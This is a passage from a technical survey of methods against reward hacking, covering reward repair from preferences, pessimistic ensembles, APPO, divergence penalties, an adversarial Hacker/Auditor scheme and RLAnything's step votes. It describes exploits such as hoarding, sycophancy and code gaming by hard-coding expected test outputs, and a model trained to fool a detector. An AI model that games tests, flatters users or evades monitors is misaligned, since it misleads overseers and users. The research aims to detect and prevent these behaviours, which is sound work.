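*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes Preference-Based Reward Repair, which starts from a hand-written reward and learns only a correction $g$ for each step. In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the policy has found an exploit, the comparison is likely to expose it.

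Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to a trajectory in which self-driving cars block a slip road, and 4 to ordinary driving. The rater prefers ordinary driving. The correction can raise the second trajectory or lower the first, and a preference alone doesn't say which. The loss therefore has two extra terms:

$$L(g)=L_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{written}}+g)+\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_{\text{right}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb E_{\text{wrong}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

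The first term is an average over pairs that the written reward ranks correctly, where the correction should stay near zero. The second is an average over pairs that it ranks wrongly, where the preferred trajectory should keep its score and the other's score should fall. Without these terms, the repaired reward overvalued the reference policy's mediocre actions. Both terms apply to a trajectory's total correction, so errors at single steps can still cancel out.

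The method was tested on four simulated tasks: traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and a small grid where the agent waters tomatoes. A program supplied the preferences. The repaired rewards led to policies that outperformed the reference policy in every task and matched or beat every competing method by the end. In every task except traffic control, the method was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round. The results are averages over three runs.

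The choice of comparisons mattered even when the loss was the same. A competing method that picked pairs by ensemble disagreement used preferences less efficiently in three of the four tasks.

The paper used whole trajectories to simulate human raters, although they make credit harder to assign than short segments do. Segments could have been labelled by regret, which is closer to human judgement but takes an enormous amount of computation in these continuous tasks, or by summed reward, which is easy to compute but unlike human judgement. With whole trajectories, the researchers didn't have to choose between the two rules. They suspect that the harder credit assignment caused some of the noise in their results. Because they chose whole trajectories to make simulation easier, their choice is not evidence that real raters should judge whole trajectories.

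Repairing a written reward requires a reference policy, an initial reward worth repairing, and a new round of training after each batch of labels. The repaired reward could still be exploited in insulin dosing, where performance eventually deteriorated when the researchers trained policies for longer on the final rewards. Performance held up in traffic control and the pandemic task.

### Ensembles and the worst plausible reward

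An ensemble can also supply the reward itself. All three parcel networks give two deliveries a total reward of 2, but they give four pick-ups 0.4, 2 and 3.6. The average for hoarding is also 2, so an agent trained on the average still has no reason to prefer delivering. The minimum for hoarding is 0.4, so an agent trained on the minimum delivers.

The minimum has to apply to total rewards. If the software instead takes the lowest reward at each step, a pick-up and a delivery are each worth 0.1, so two deliveries with their pick-ups total 0.4, the same as four pick-ups. This discards the information from the labels that the two rewards sum to 1.

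Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, look for the worst case without an ensemble. Their method, APPO, sets a policy $\pi$ against a reward $r$. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the data and $\hat r$ the reward fitted to the labels, the adversary picks the reward that minimises

$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1}\Big|\big(r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big)-\big(\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big)\Big| ,$$

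and the policy then maximises its lead over $\mu$ under that reward. The last term charges the adversary for changing the difference in score between two trajectories from the data, but not for moving credit between steps. If the robot hoards parcels, the adversary can cut the reward for a pick-up from 0.9 to 0 and raise the reward for a delivery to 1, free of charge. Hoarding then earns nothing. Undetermined credit now counts against the policy that relies on it.

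This approach avoids the search through all plausible rewards that made earlier pessimistic algorithms impractical. It needs more unlabelled data, since halving the guaranteed shortfall takes 16 times as many trajectories instead of four times as many. The guarantee also requires trajectory coverage. The version Kang and Oh tested uses neural networks and 25-step segments, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

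APPO was tested on eight tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with 500 and with 1,000 comparisons made by a program. It did better than a standard offline algorithm with the same reward model on eight of the 16 datasets and worse on the other eight. Its success rate averaged 55%, compared with 50% for the standard algorithm, but the results varied widely by task. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, where the standard algorithm almost always failed, but 27% of the time at a sweeping task, where the standard algorithm reached 87%.

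Kang and Oh report task success and not learned return, so their results don't measure exploitation directly. APPO beat a policy trained on the true reward in two of the tasks, so part of its advantage must come from something other than resisting a faulty reward. Cautious offline algorithms can do well with a completely wrong reward by staying close to good data, so Kang and Oh chose datasets on which random or constant rewards fail.

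### Penalties for leaving the data

A more direct way to keep an agent near familiar behaviour is to subtract a penalty from its learned return:

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\beta F(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $F$ measures how far the policy is from a reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. For language models, $F$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' distributions over answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without this penalty the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward instead of improving.

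In tasks with many steps, $F$ can compare the actions that two policies choose or the states that they visit. Suppose a reference driving policy turns into a side road 1% of the time and then stays on it for 100 steps. The learned reward is too high by 1 at every step on the side road, and a new policy always makes the turn. The new policy differs from the reference in a single choice, so the action divergence is $\ln 100$ spread over 101 steps, or about 0.05 per step. The divergence between the states visited is about 4.6. With $\beta=1$, the false gain of almost 1 per step exceeds the action penalty but not the state penalty. Raising $\beta$ more than twentyfold would make the action penalty exceed the false gain, but it would also discourage harmless changes elsewhere.

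*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites a 2024 finding by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalties on visited states often work better, and uses the best of their variants as a baseline. That baseline still did worse than repairing the reward. When the reference policy is poor, a high $\beta$ keeps the agent close to its poor behaviour, while a low $\beta$ lets the agent exploit the reward.

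Neither penalty addresses undetermined credit between familiar steps. In the example of the two drivers who never change roads, a reference policy that imitates both would choose either road with equal probability at each step. The overvalued route "a, then b" visits the same towns as the labelled route "a, then a", and both differ equally from the reference policy. Both routes therefore receive the same penalty, and the agent still chooses the overvalued one.

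### Training an adversary to find exploits

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one language model to exploit a frozen reward model and a small classifier to catch it. The first model, the Hacker, earns more for answers that score highly and escape detection. The classifier, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. A new model then trains on the reward

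$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=2$, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.73 if $A=0.9$ and to 0.04 if $A=0.2$. The formula works only for positive scores. It would raise a suspicious answer's score from −2 to −0.08 if $A=0.2$, so it would need changing for step rewards centred on zero.

The experiments also tested penalties and ensembles. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model doesn't stick to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming is how often it cheats on the visible tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. The last column uses tests the model couldn't see.

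| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Learned reward alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Divergence penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
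| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The penalty and the ensemble each removed less than a third of the code gaming, and both made the model considerably less helpful. The Auditor removed about two-thirds with almost no loss of helpfulness. With the Auditor, the model still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's lead over the retrained reward model to continuous monitoring. But they freeze the Auditor before the final training run, so it is also a fixed score that a policy might learn to exploit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced gaming on code only from 61.3% to 48.2%. The method took about 72 hours on eight GPUs and needs access to the reward model's activations.

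All these results concern rewards for whole answers. A per-step version would face a further difficulty, because an exploit can consist entirely of normal steps. Each pick-up by the hoarding robot looks like a pick-up in a good segment, so an auditor would have to judge the whole segment, rather than one step at a time, to detect the exploit.

### Combining step scores with an outcome check

Where a program can check the result, its verdict can be part of every step's reward. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, do this for agents that operate a computer or play text games. A run's outcome $O$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A language model votes $m$ times on each step, with $S_{i,j}=1$ for approval and −1 for rejection, and step $i$ earns

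$$R_i = O+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}S_{i,j}.$$

The average is over repeated votes on one step. With the default weight of $\lambda=1$, a step in a failed run earns $-1+1=0$ if every vote approves it, and a step in a successful run earns $1-1=0$ if every vote rejects it, so the two runs tie if all their steps are voted on this way. Steps in successful runs earn at least $1-\lambda$ and steps in failed runs earn at most $\lambda-1$, so a successful run is guaranteed to score higher than a failed one only if $\lambda$ is below 1.

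Wang and colleagues tried three weights in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Failed run, all votes approve | Successful run, all votes reject | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | −0.75 | 0.75 | 48.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 54.1% |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 53.3% |

The only weight that guarantees the right order produced the worst agent. The step votes evidently carry useful information, and a low weight reduces their influence. A weight of 0.8 or 0.9 might keep both the guarantee and the useful information, but the experiment tested no weights between ¼ and 1.

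Even with a low weight $\lambda$ on the step votes, the outcome doesn't always limit their influence. The training algorithm standardises each step's reward against the same step in other attempts at the task. If all eight attempts fail, they share the same $O$, so subtracting the average removes it, and dividing by the standard deviation then removes $\lambda$. On the hardest tasks, the step votes alone therefore determine the update, at full strength. Standardisation also protects against padding, because each step gets credit only for its own reward and extra steps don't accumulate more.

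The voting model also keeps learning. Each vote receives a reward of $R_i\cdot S_{i,j}$, so with $\lambda$ at or below 1 the model gets no reward for approving a step in a failed run, even if the step was sound. Like other methods that infer step labels from whole trajectories, this one can mislabel single steps. After training, the voting model for ALFWorld agreed with a stronger model's judgements of single steps only 56% of the time, up from 47%. Updating it still raised the agent's success rate from 51.1% to 55.6%, and on computer tasks from 48.3% to 49.6%.

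The method needs three votes on every step and a checker for every training task. For computer tasks, the checker is usually a script that someone has to write. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the votes alone, using a voting model that had already learned from outcomes, and report better results than with outcomes alone. That would remove the need for a checker during the agent's own training. But Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run without a checker was also stable for 200 updates before it collapsed, so Wang and colleagues' result needs a longer test.
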